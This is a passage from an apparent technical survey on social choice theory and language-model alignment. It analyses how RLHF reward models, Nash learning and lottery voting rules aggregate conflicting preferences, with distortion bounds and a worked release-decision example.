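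For two options, Caragiannis and colleagues propose a rule called Q-plurality. The option that most people prefer wins, and the other option gets a probability equal to the lowest quantile level among the winner's supporters. Suppose the developer and the users prefer S, the affected group and the regulator prefer L, and the tie goes to S. If the developer's level is 0.2 and the users' is 0.3, S gets 80% and L gets 20%. The developer and the users both judge this lottery as if it were S. If the affected group's level is 0.85, it judges the lottery as if it were L, because the 80% chance of S is below its level. The regulator, with a level of 0.1, judges the lottery as if it were S and is disappointed.

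The lottery is efficient because the regulator would be satisfied only if the chance of S fell to 10%, and then both supporters of S would judge the lottery as equivalent to L. The rule is also strategyproof, because the supporters of S already have what they want and an opponent who pretended to support S could only make S more likely. An opponent can't gain by misstating their quantile level either, since it has no effect on the lottery.

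With three options, the result depends on the levels.

| Everyone's level | Efficient and strategyproof rules |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Only dictatorships |
| From 1/3 to below 1/2 | Another rule exists for three or more people |
| From 1/2 to below 2/3 | A coin toss between the two options with the most first places |
| 2/3 or higher | An equal draw among all three options |

The last three rows show what is possible, and other rules may work too. Dictatorship is unavoidable in the first row because any lottery over three options gives one of them a probability of at least 1/3, and nobody with a level below 1/3 can judge the lottery better than that option. The group might as well choose that option outright, so lotteries add nothing and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

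The rule for the second row resembles majority voting. An option with more than half the first places wins. An option with exactly half wins if one designated person ranks it first. Otherwise the group picks the option that nobody ranks last, or, if there isn't one, picks among all three at random with equal probability. Suppose the release group has already rejected W. L has exactly half the first places, from the regulator and the affected group. If the designated person is either of these, L wins. If it is the developer or the users, S wins because nobody ranks it last. The rule isn't a dictatorship, but the choice between S and L again depends on one designated person. With only two people who share a level in this range, dictatorship is the only rule that works.

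These results avoid dictatorship by assuming that people ignore a considerable chance of a bad outcome. At a level of 2/3, the affected group is as happy with an equal draw among F, S and L as with L for certain, even though the draw has a one-in-three chance of picking F. A group that F might ruin would presumably have a low level, and if everyone else is equally cautious, dictatorship is the only rule left. Caragiannis and colleagues do not settle which rules work for larger sets of options and for most mixtures of high and low levels.

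### Honesty needs rankings, but efficiency needs strengths

Majority voting between two options rewards honesty, but it doesn't account for how much each party cares about the outcome. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that asking the parties how much they care doesn't help if they can exaggerate.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker form of honesty, which requires only that telling the truth be each person's best policy on average when everyone else is truthful. Suppose each person has a private number between −1 and 1, the utility of one option minus the utility of the other, and there are no payments. The numbers may be correlated, but their joint distribution is continuous and gives every region of possible combinations a positive chance. A rule is efficient if, before people learn their own numbers, no other rule gives somebody higher expected utility and nobody lower. Under these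 assumptions, a rule is both efficient and incentive compatible only if it is a dictatorship.

Efficiency requires adding up everyone's numbers, each with a fixed weight, and choosing an option by the sign of the total. Suppose the weights are equal and positive numbers favour S. The developer has 0.2, the users 0.1, the regulator −0.3 and the affected group −0.9. The total is −0.9, so L wins. But if the developer and the users both report 1, the total becomes 0.8 and S wins. Anyone with some influence gains on average by reporting the largest number in their favour, however little they care. If all four do so, the total is zero, the same tie as in the 2–2 vote.

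Kikuchi and Koriyama also give a more general explanation. Changing the unit and zero of someone's utilities doesn't change which lotteries they prefer. If reporting one version of those utilities improved their expected result, they would report it whether or not it was true, so an incentive-compatible rule must ignore the difference between versions. An efficient rule can't ignore it, because total utility depends on the size of each number. They conclude that incentive-compatible rules can combine only ordinal information, although efficiency requires cardinal information.

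The first half of that conclusion is better supported for two options than for three. With two, changing the unit and zero of a person's utility scale preserves only the order of the options, as in Blackorby and Bossert's argument. With three, it also preserves whether the middle option is closer to the best or the worst. That information affects which lotteries a person prefers, so this argument doesn't rule out an incentive-compatible rule that uses it. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite further work on when incentive compatibility does limit a rule to using rankings.

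Payments could also make exaggeration costly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward labellers for truthful reports even when nobody can check the answers. But in the release decision, the developer could probably pay far more for its preferred plan than the affected group could, so their offers would partly reflect their wealth.

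## How language-model training combines rankings

Companies that train language models usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape a single model with many people's preferences. Annotators see a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

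*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard version assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. If three out of four annotators pick the same answer, the method treats the split as one shared preference that produces that choice 75% of the time. This is sensible if the fourth annotator was careless, but if the fourth has different values, the fitting procedure is resolving a disagreement and so acts as a group decision rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

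### Why the reward follows Borda's rule

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and predicts that an annotator will prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1.1 means a 75% chance. Each recorded choice adds a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

and engineers look for the rewards with the smallest total loss. These rewards look like cardinal utilities. But if annotators always pick the answer they prefer, the gaps reflect only how many people prefer each answer, and not how strongly.

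Suppose every answer can have its own reward and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share who prefer y to z. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss for that pair in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero over all the other answers:

Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. If we count each answer as tying with itself, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

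Suppose the four stakeholders in the release decision are the annotators, and four answers recommend staged release (S), licensed-only release (L), full release (F) and withholding (W). The answers' Borda scores are 8, 7, 5 and 4. The fitted rewards, centred on zero, are 0.53, 0.26, −0.26 and −0.53.

The next step can magnify these gaps. Engineers usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With ideal training, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr(y)), where a higher β means a weaker penalty. If the original model gave all four answers equally often, the trained model would give S 39% of the time and L 30% with a β of 1, but S 94% and L 6% with a β of 10, although the stakeholders split 2–2 between S and L.

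### Taking majority labels first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 or 0, or one half for a tie. The left side of the equation counts the majority contests that y wins, so the rewards rank answers by Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. An answer that wins every contest has no finite best-fitting reward, so engineers have to add a penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the ranking.

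The two rules can disagree about the best answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red has 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward. With majority labels, blue gets the highest reward because three of the five people prefer it to each of the other colours. These labels omit the size of each majority, so a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win.

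### The reward depends on which answers were sampled

In RLHF, the candidates are whatever answers someone generated, rather than a fixed list as in an election. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating one of these answers chosen at random.

In the colour example, blue's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than red's against a red or blue answer. Against a green answer, red wins 100% of the time and blue wins 60%. Red therefore gets the higher reward exactly when more than a fifth of the sampled answers are green. Adding several wordings of "green" to a pool of mostly red and blue answers can make red the winner, and adding wordings of "blue" can reverse this, even though none of the five people changes their ranking.

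*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a majority cycle to show that leaving out comparisons can have a similar effect. In the earlier cycle, F beats L, L beats W and W beats F, each by two to one. If the data leave out the F–W comparison, F's reward exceeds W's by log 4, and the reward model predicts that 80% of people prefer F to W, although only a third do. If the F–L comparison is missing instead, L gets the highest reward.

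Near-duplicates are a bigger problem here than in elections because language models produce them constantly. A model may word the same answer in dozens of ways, and the number of wordings has little to do with what people want.

### Giving less weight to crowded answers

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that a reward model should be robust to approximate clones. If someone adds an answer close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly equal rewards, and no other reward should change much. They prove that the standard fitting method lacks this property and obtain it by changing the weights in the loss.

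The method first represents each answer as a point in a space, using an embedding, a list of numbers that describes a text. An answer's weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. The loss for a comparison between y and z is multiplied by w(y)w(z). For example, in a square space, answers at three of the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a new answer is added close to the third corner, the answer at that corner drops to 0.025 and the new one has a weight of 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is only slightly more than the original 0.375, so the rest of the data keeps most of its influence.

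The repair assumes that similar texts have similar value. Formally, for each annotator i there is a bound of the form

|r_i(x) − r_i(y)| ≤ K × distance(x, y).

An embedding that placed "this dose is safe" next to "this dose is not safe" would violate this assumption, and the method would treat the second sentence as a duplicate of the first. Halpern and colleagues observe that engineers must now decide when two answers count as close, rather than find duplicates.

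The weighted fit still follows a form of Borda's rule, but it compares each answer with a random point in the embedding space instead of a random sampled answer. Whether red or blue wins now depends on how much of the space lies closest to green. This is more stable than counting wordings, but there is no obvious reason to give equal volumes of the space equal influence.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". The model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art had the highest. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards on both sets of data. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and say it doesn't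 show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, whereas each answer in the test appeared in only one comparison.

### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

Borda's rule never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less. But the link to Borda's rule assumed that every answer has its own reward. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing the weight on one feature changes many rewards.

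*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. It proves that the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses.

In an invented example, two-thirds of the annotators judge answers only by helpfulness and one-third only by harmlessness. The example follows a construction by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

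| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 0.47 |
| C | 4 | −5 | 0.94 |

The majority ranks the answers C, B, A, and the minority ranks them A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry fit assigns rewards in the majority's order. But the only weights that produce these rewards are −0.16 on helpfulness and −0.31 on harmlessness, so the reward model penalises two qualities that no annotator dislikes. Another answer, A⁺, scores 0.01 on both features, and it gets a lower reward than A even though every annotator prefers it. Both weights stay negative even if the annotators also compare A⁺ with the other three answers.

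Disagreement is part of the cause, because when annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction. Here they disagree about every pair among A, B and C, which fixes the three rewards and therefore the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a limited budget, whose allocation depends most on comparisons in common directions or between very different answers. A⁺ and A are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that an explicit cap on the weights can cause the same failure with a single annotator.

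Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters even though thousands of annotators will rarely all agree, because the voters can also be principles. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. It is fairly common for one answer to be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, and a reward model that ranks it lower is clearly wrong.

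Majority labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for linear rewards must sometimes violate unanimity if it uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so it may go against the unanimous one when no set of weights can satisfy every majority.

More flexible reward models can also reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy construct examples for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with limits on the size of the network's parameters. They conjecture that such examples also exist for deeper networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their example for polynomials of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or 112 for degree 10. These are worst cases, and neither paper measures how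 often this happens in trained reward models.

### Two ways to restore unanimity

Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule. The rule selects from the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it picks the one that puts the answer with the highest possible Copeland score first, then the answer with the highest possible score second, and so on. Solving a series of linear programs finds this ranking efficiently. The ranking matches every majority preference whenever some set of weights can produce a ranking that does. However, the rule requires the majority preference on every pair of answers and a list of the unanimous preferences, and ordinary datasets contain too few comparisons to provide them. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples.

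Hollender and Kraiczy keep the same loss but change the data. The differences between two answers' features give their comparison a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights, the best-fitting linear reward respects every unanimous preference. If the fitted weights ranked some unanimously preferred direction wrongly, turning them towards that direction without changing their overall size would bring them closer to every annotator's weights. This would lower every annotator's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

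Engineers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the example, this alone gives A⁺ a higher reward than A. Even coverage is harder to achieve and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. It is also unclear what even coverage means in an embedding, and the weighted loss for near-duplicates has the same problem. Even with ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict the majorities.

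### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach is to do without rewards altogether. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, engineers fit a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a majority cycle. They then look for the language model π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

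max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers an answer from π to one from π′.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery. For any two answers, the share of people who prefer the first is one half plus half the majority margin, so a lottery with the best worst-case share also has the best worst-case margin. The best worst-case share is one half, since an opponent can always copy π. The proof allows for indifferent annotators if they choose at random. In practice, people may favour whichever answer they see first, so the order of the answers has to vary.

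When there are only a few possible answers, a linear program can find the maximal lottery. A language model can produce far too many answers for that, so engineers use self-play. The current model and an opponent, often based on its own earlier versions, answer the same prompts. The preference model judges the answers, and training makes the winning kinds more likely. Engineers then update the opponent and repeat the process. Both sides are penalised for drifting from the original model, which ensures that there is only one equilibrium but moves the result away from the exact maximal lottery. The main drawback, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is that training has to solve a problem with two opposing sides, which is harder than maximising a fixed reward.

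Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can. In the release decision, S and L are tied, so any mixture of them is a maximal lottery. If a bare majority preferred a new wording of L to every other answer, that wording would get all the probability.

Pásztor and colleagues object to the randomness because it makes a model give different answers to the same question when preferences form a cycle. In their alternative, Stackelberg learning, one player answers first, and a second player sees the answer and tries to improve on it. A single model can learn both roles. Suppose a user's favourite answer is one of three in an evenly balanced cycle. Three independent draws from the maximal lottery include it 70% of the time. With Stackelberg learning, each revision beats the answer before it, so an initial answer and two revisions cover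 all three answers, including the favourite.

### Comparing Nash learning with reward training

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on the colour example. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons and asked the trained models for a favourite colour. Reward training made the model answer "red" almost every time, and the Nash method made it answer "blue". When the researchers removed green, both methods produced "blue". When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time, while reward training settled on green in the run they show.

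This confirms that the methods behave like the voting rules they resemble, even with a real language model. It doesn't establish that blue is the better answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red counterintuitive, but two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. In the Zurich experiment, most students facing a similar three-to-two split chose the compromise.

Pásztor and colleagues fitted a preference model to HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, with three methods for 1,000 steps each. Each score below is the preference model's average rating of one method's answers against a rival's, where 0.5 is a tie.

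| Training method | Against the original model | Against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 0.593 | – |
| Nash learning | 0.721 | 0.607 |
| Stackelberg, first answer | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Stackelberg, revised answer | 0.800 | 0.656 |

The lead over reward training is similar to the one in the original work by Munos and colleagues, whose Nash method won 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation task. But the newer test used the preference model itself to judge the answers, and Nash learning trains a model to do well on that preference model's judgements. Human judges might have found a smaller difference.

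Results from larger tests are less clear. Pásztor and colleagues also applied Stackelberg learning to an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model judges the answers, the Stackelberg model's first answers had a win rate of 35.0% after a correction for length, against 33.4% for the DPO model. Without the correction, the Stackelberg model had 25.6% and the DPO model 40.2%. The DPO model also followed checkable instructions more often (75.2% against 71.7%). The two models learned from different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pits a model against several opponents at once and reports better results than earlier Nash methods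 on tests of instruction-following, but that comparison covers only Nash methods.

### Whose choices the data contain

Reward training and Nash learning both start from annotators' choices, and Halpern and colleagues note that the annotators are a small subset of the people whose views matter. The prompts can be just as selective a sample. Procaccia and colleagues mention that Anthropic let crowdworkers write prompts on any topic they liked.

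The data rarely contain anyone's full ranking. An annotator usually judges scattered pairs, and often only one person judges a given pair, so it can be hard to tell whether people disagree with each other or are individually unsure. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most didn't report how much their annotators agreed.

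Neither method guarantees that regulators, or people affected by a system they don't use, will be included. Their preferences are included only if someone recruits them as annotators or writes their concerns into the instructions, and even then each choice is one data point among many. If every annotator shared the users' ranking of the release plans (S, F, L, W), then Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery would all choose S, and the reward model would rank full release second. Reweighting that data could not reveal that the affected group ranks full release last.

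## The welfare lost when strength of preference is unknown

Even when the right people take part and report honestly, the same rankings can come from very different utilities. In both cases below, the four stakeholders rank the release plans as they did at the start. Each scores their worst plan 0 and their best plan 100, and we assume for now that a point represents the same amount of welfare for every stakeholder.

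| Case 1 | F | S | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 90 | 85 | 0 |
| Users | 90 | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| Regulator | 0 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Affected group | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 190 | 255 | 365 | 150 |

| Case 2 | F | S | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Users | 95 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Regulator | 0 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Affected group | 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
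| Total | 195 | 295 | 120 | 105 |

In case 1, the developer and the users would give up little by accepting licensed-only release (L) instead of staged release (S), while the affected group would gain a great deal. L has the highest total, 365, compared with 255 for S. In case 2, L is almost worthless to the developer and the users and barely helps the affected group, so S has the highest total, 295, compared with 120 for L.

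The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat the cases alike and can't find the best plan in both. A group that picks S gets 70% of the best total in case 1, and a group that picks L gets 41% in case 2. A lottery that picks S with probability 2/3 and L otherwise gets about 80% on average in either case.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's objection

These losses matter only if a group ought to care about total utility. Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that it should in a theorem of 1955, which has three premises. Each stakeholder maximises expected utility when choosing between lotteries. The group does too. And if every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, which is a form of the Pareto principle. Harsanyi proved that the group must then value an option x by a weighted sum,

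W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where u_i is stakeholder i's utility and a_i is a fixed weight. If the group must also prefer whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

The proof uses mixtures of lotteries. Each lottery gives the four stakeholders a list of four utilities. By the Pareto premise, two lotteries with the same list have the same value for the group, so the group's value depends only on the list. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each stakeholder the average of their two utilities and gives the group the average of its two values, because the stakeholders and the group all maximise expected utility. The group's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities plus a constant, because only a function of that form always assigns the average of two lists the average of their values.

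The result is striking because none of the premises involves adding up welfare. But the theorem does not determine the weights. The totals in the tables give all four stakeholders a weight of 1. If a point for the developer or the users counted more than 6.5 times as much as a point for the other two, S would beat L in case 1, and the premises allow such weights.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the group maximises expected utility. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them. But a group that maximises expected utility can't prefer the coin toss if it doesn't mind who gets the benefit.

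Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because numbers that predict people's choices between lotteries may not measure their welfare. Suppose two people dislike risk, so each chooses the lottery with the highest expected square root of their welfare. An unequal plan gives them welfare of 81 and 1, and an equal plan gives them 36 each. The unequal plan has more total welfare, 82 against 72. But under the theorem, the group ranks plans by a weighted sum of the square roots. With equal weights, the sum is 10 for the unequal plan and 12 for the equal one, so the group picks the equal plan.

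Harsanyi replied that the risks a person will take for an outcome show how much it matters to them. That claim about psychology may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Someone who rejects it can accept all three premises and still deny that the group should maximise total welfare.

### Distortion

Research on distortion sets this dispute aside. It takes total utility as the standard and asks how far a ranking-only rule can fall short. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006. As Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) define it in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, the distortion of a rule f is the largest possible value of

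(highest total utility of any option) / (expected total utility of f's choice),

over all profiles and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option. A distortion of 3 means that it can end up with as little as a third of the best total.

Without some limit on utilities, a fixed rule (one that picks a single option without a lottery) can do arbitrarily badly. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes an electorate in which all voters but one prefer the same option, while the remaining voter's utility for the other option is as large as we like. Researchers therefore normalise utilities. Under the unit-range assumption, each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, as in the two cases if we divide by 100. Under the more common unit-sum assumption, each person's utilities add up to 1.

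On the 0–100 scale, choosing S has a worst ratio of 3. The users always give S 100 points because it is their favourite. In the worst case, they also give L nearly 100, the regulator and the affected group give L nearly 100 and S nearly 0, and the developer gives both nearly 0. The totals are then close to 300 for L and 100 for S. Choosing L also has a worst ratio of 3, while full release (F) and withholding (W) each have a worst ratio of 4. S and L are therefore tied on distortion, as they were under majority voting.

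With m options and unit-sum utilities, the lowest possible distortion for a fixed rule is of the order of m², and plurality rule achieves it. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places, and each voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to that voter, so the winner's total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most m².

Under Borda and Copeland, the ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's has no finite bound. Suppose three people rank four options A > B > C > D, C > B > D > A, and D > B > A > C. B is everyone's second choice and wins under both rules, but if each person cares only about their favourite, B's total utility is zero.

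Lotteries do much better, with a best possible distortion of the order of √m. An example with 100 options shows why they can't avoid the loss altogether. Suppose 100 people are divided into ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. If its ten supporters care only about that option, while the other 90 people value all 100 options almost equally, at 0.01 each, the option's total is 10.9. The lottery's expected total is at most 1.9, which is 5.7 times smaller. The rankings would be the same whichever group cared so much, so the rule can't use them to determine which option should have a higher probability.

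An order of growth gives little information about a choice between four plans, so Ebadian and colleagues calculated values for short lists under the unit-sum assumption. Their lottery rules score each option by its places in the rankings, then draw one option at random with probability proportional to its score.

| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed scoring rule found | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |
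| Draw by number of first places | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Draw by Borda score | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Best draw by score | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Lower limit for any lottery rule | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |

For four options, the best draw scores the places about 0.72, 0.20, 0.07 and nearly 0. In the release decision, it would pick S 30% of the time, L 27%, F 23% and W 20%. Its guarantee is nearly four times as good as the best fixed scoring rule's, but 43% of the time the group would get F or W, the two plans that half of its members rank last.

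### When utilities are distances

Much lower bounds on the loss are possible if people and options have positions in some space, and how bad an option is for a person is measured by its distance from them. Each person ranks the nearest option first, and the best option has the lowest total distance to everyone. The rule doesn't need the positions, and the bounds depend only on the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour).

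No fixed rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose only S and L remain, two stakeholders prefer S and two prefer L, and the rule picks S. The two who prefer L might be at a distance of 0 from L and 2 from S, while the two who prefer S are at a distance of 1 from both. The total distance is then 6 for S and 2 for L, a ratio of 3. If the rule picks L, swapping S and L in this example gives the same ratio. Picking S or L with equal probability gives an expected total distance of 4 in both cases, so its ratio is 2.

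In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a fixed rule that always achieves 3. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) explain the test behind it in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*. The rule looks for an option x that allows us to assign each person v a different partner u, possibly v themselves, such that v likes x at least as much as the partner's favourite, t. If o is the best option, then

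distance(v, x) ≤ distance(v, t)
≤ distance(v, o) + distance(o, u) + distance(u, t)
≤ distance(v, o) + 2 × distance(u, o).

The last step holds because t is at least as close to u as o is. When we add this up over everyone, the total for x is at most three times the total for o.

S passes this test if we assign the regulator to the developer, the affected group to the regulator, the developer to the affected group, and the users to themselves. L passes too. F fails because the regulator and the affected group both rank it last, so each would need the developer as a partner.

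The distortion bounds for lottery rules improved rapidly in 2026. Moses Charikar and colleagues had reached 2.753 in 2024. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists two independent proofs of 2.5, followed by 2.1441 in *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) and then 2.1248 by Cai and colleagues. No lottery rule can do better than about 2.1126, so the remaining gap is about 0.012.

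The same work shows that a lottery rule can guarantee lower distortion when it uses more of the information in voters' rankings. If it uses only the winner of each majority contest, the best distortion it can guarantee is 4. If it also uses the size of each majority, it can guarantee 3, which *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) notes is also the distortion of an option that beats every other by majority. Full rankings lower the guaranteed distortion to 2.1248 or less.

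A lottery over many options is hard to explain and audit, so Seddighin and Seddighin ask whether a lottery over two is enough. They prove that some two-option lottery always beats 3, but the margin their proof guarantees is far too small to matter in practice. No two-option lottery can guarantee better than 7/3.

The assumption about distances may be too strong for the release decision. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that it implies that if one person likes X and Y, and another likes X, the second person must like Y too. Case 1 violates this condition if we treat each plan's shortfall from 100 as a distance. The developer is 10 away from S and 15 from L, and the affected group is 5 from L. By the triangle inequality, the affected group should be at most 30 from S, but its shortfall there is 95. The assumption therefore excludes the situation that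 makes case 1 troubling, in which the developer finds two plans similar but the affected group finds one far worse than the other.

### Why comparisons don't identify welfare

Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to language-model training. They assume that each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and picks answer y over answer z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person at a time. The parameter η (eta) measures how reliably people pick the answer they like more. If η is 10, a utility gap of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of picking the preferred answer, and a gap of 1 makes that choice almost certain.

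These errors contain some information about strength of preference. Someone who barely prefers one answer often picks the other, so if we could ask the same person about the same pair many times, we could estimate the utility gap between the answers from how often they picked each one. But training data rarely include such repeats. Halpern and colleagues explain that, unless choice probabilities are a linear function of the utility gap, two populations can choose each answer at the same rates and still differ in average utility, even with only two answers.

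Suppose η is 10. For 32% of annotators, answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0. For the other 68%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.1. The minority almost always picks A, while the majority picks B 73% of the time, so each answer wins about half of the comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.32, over four times B's 0.07. If everyone were indifferent between the two answers, each would also win half the time.

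Now hide A among many other answers that each annotator values exactly as they value B. Every pair still splits evenly, so no method can find A except by luck. Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

That is about 1.08 when η is 1 and 5 when η is 10. If each person gives several comparisons, the limit still applies to a wide class of methods, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

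Maximal lotteries match this limit exactly, and therefore so does idealised Nash learning. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the curve σ with straight lines to show that

win rate − ½ ≤ η(¼ × lottery's average utility − k × rival's average utility),

where k = (σ(η) − ½)/η. The left side is at least zero, so the rival's average utility is at most 1/(4k) times the lottery's, and 1/(4k) equals the limit above.

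Reward training without a penalty for changing the model picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when η is large, Borda's distortion is at least about η, which is twice the figure for maximal lotteries. They also prove that it grows no faster than η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers this upper bound to exactly twice the limit for maximal lotteries and proves the same bound for Copeland.

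Their results reverse the ranking of rules found under error-free voting. In the earlier example, three people's second choice, B, was worth nothing to them. If people make errors, those who care only about their favourite put the remaining options in random order, so B no longer collects all the second places. Plurality does worse, because errors spread first places across many options. With 100 options and an η of 2, a person who values one option at 1 and the rest at 0 ranks it first only 7% of the time. Choosing the option a random person ranks first would then lose 93% of the available welfare on average, even if everyone valued the same option.

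Alipour and Goyal conclude that distortion now supports rules that theorists already favoured for other reasons. But the improvement depends on everyone having the same η. A careful annotator with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences, and in the model the careful annotator's consistency counts as strength of preference. The guarantee also gets worse as people become more reliable, because their choices no longer reveal how much they care.

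### A dispute about reward training

Gölz and colleagues prove that their bound for Nash learning holds no matter how close the model must stay to its original version. They also prove that requiring the model to stay close can make the distortion of reward training grow exponentially with η.

In a rough version of their construction, η is 10, and almost all annotators value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. One annotator in 1,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but because of that one annotator, B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.10% of the time against 0.06%). If C appears in almost every comparison, B therefore gets a higher reward than A. If the original model also almost never produces C and has to stay close to its original behavior, training shifts it from A to B, whose average utility is 100 times lower. The error would be harmless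 if the model could answer with C, which has the highest reward.

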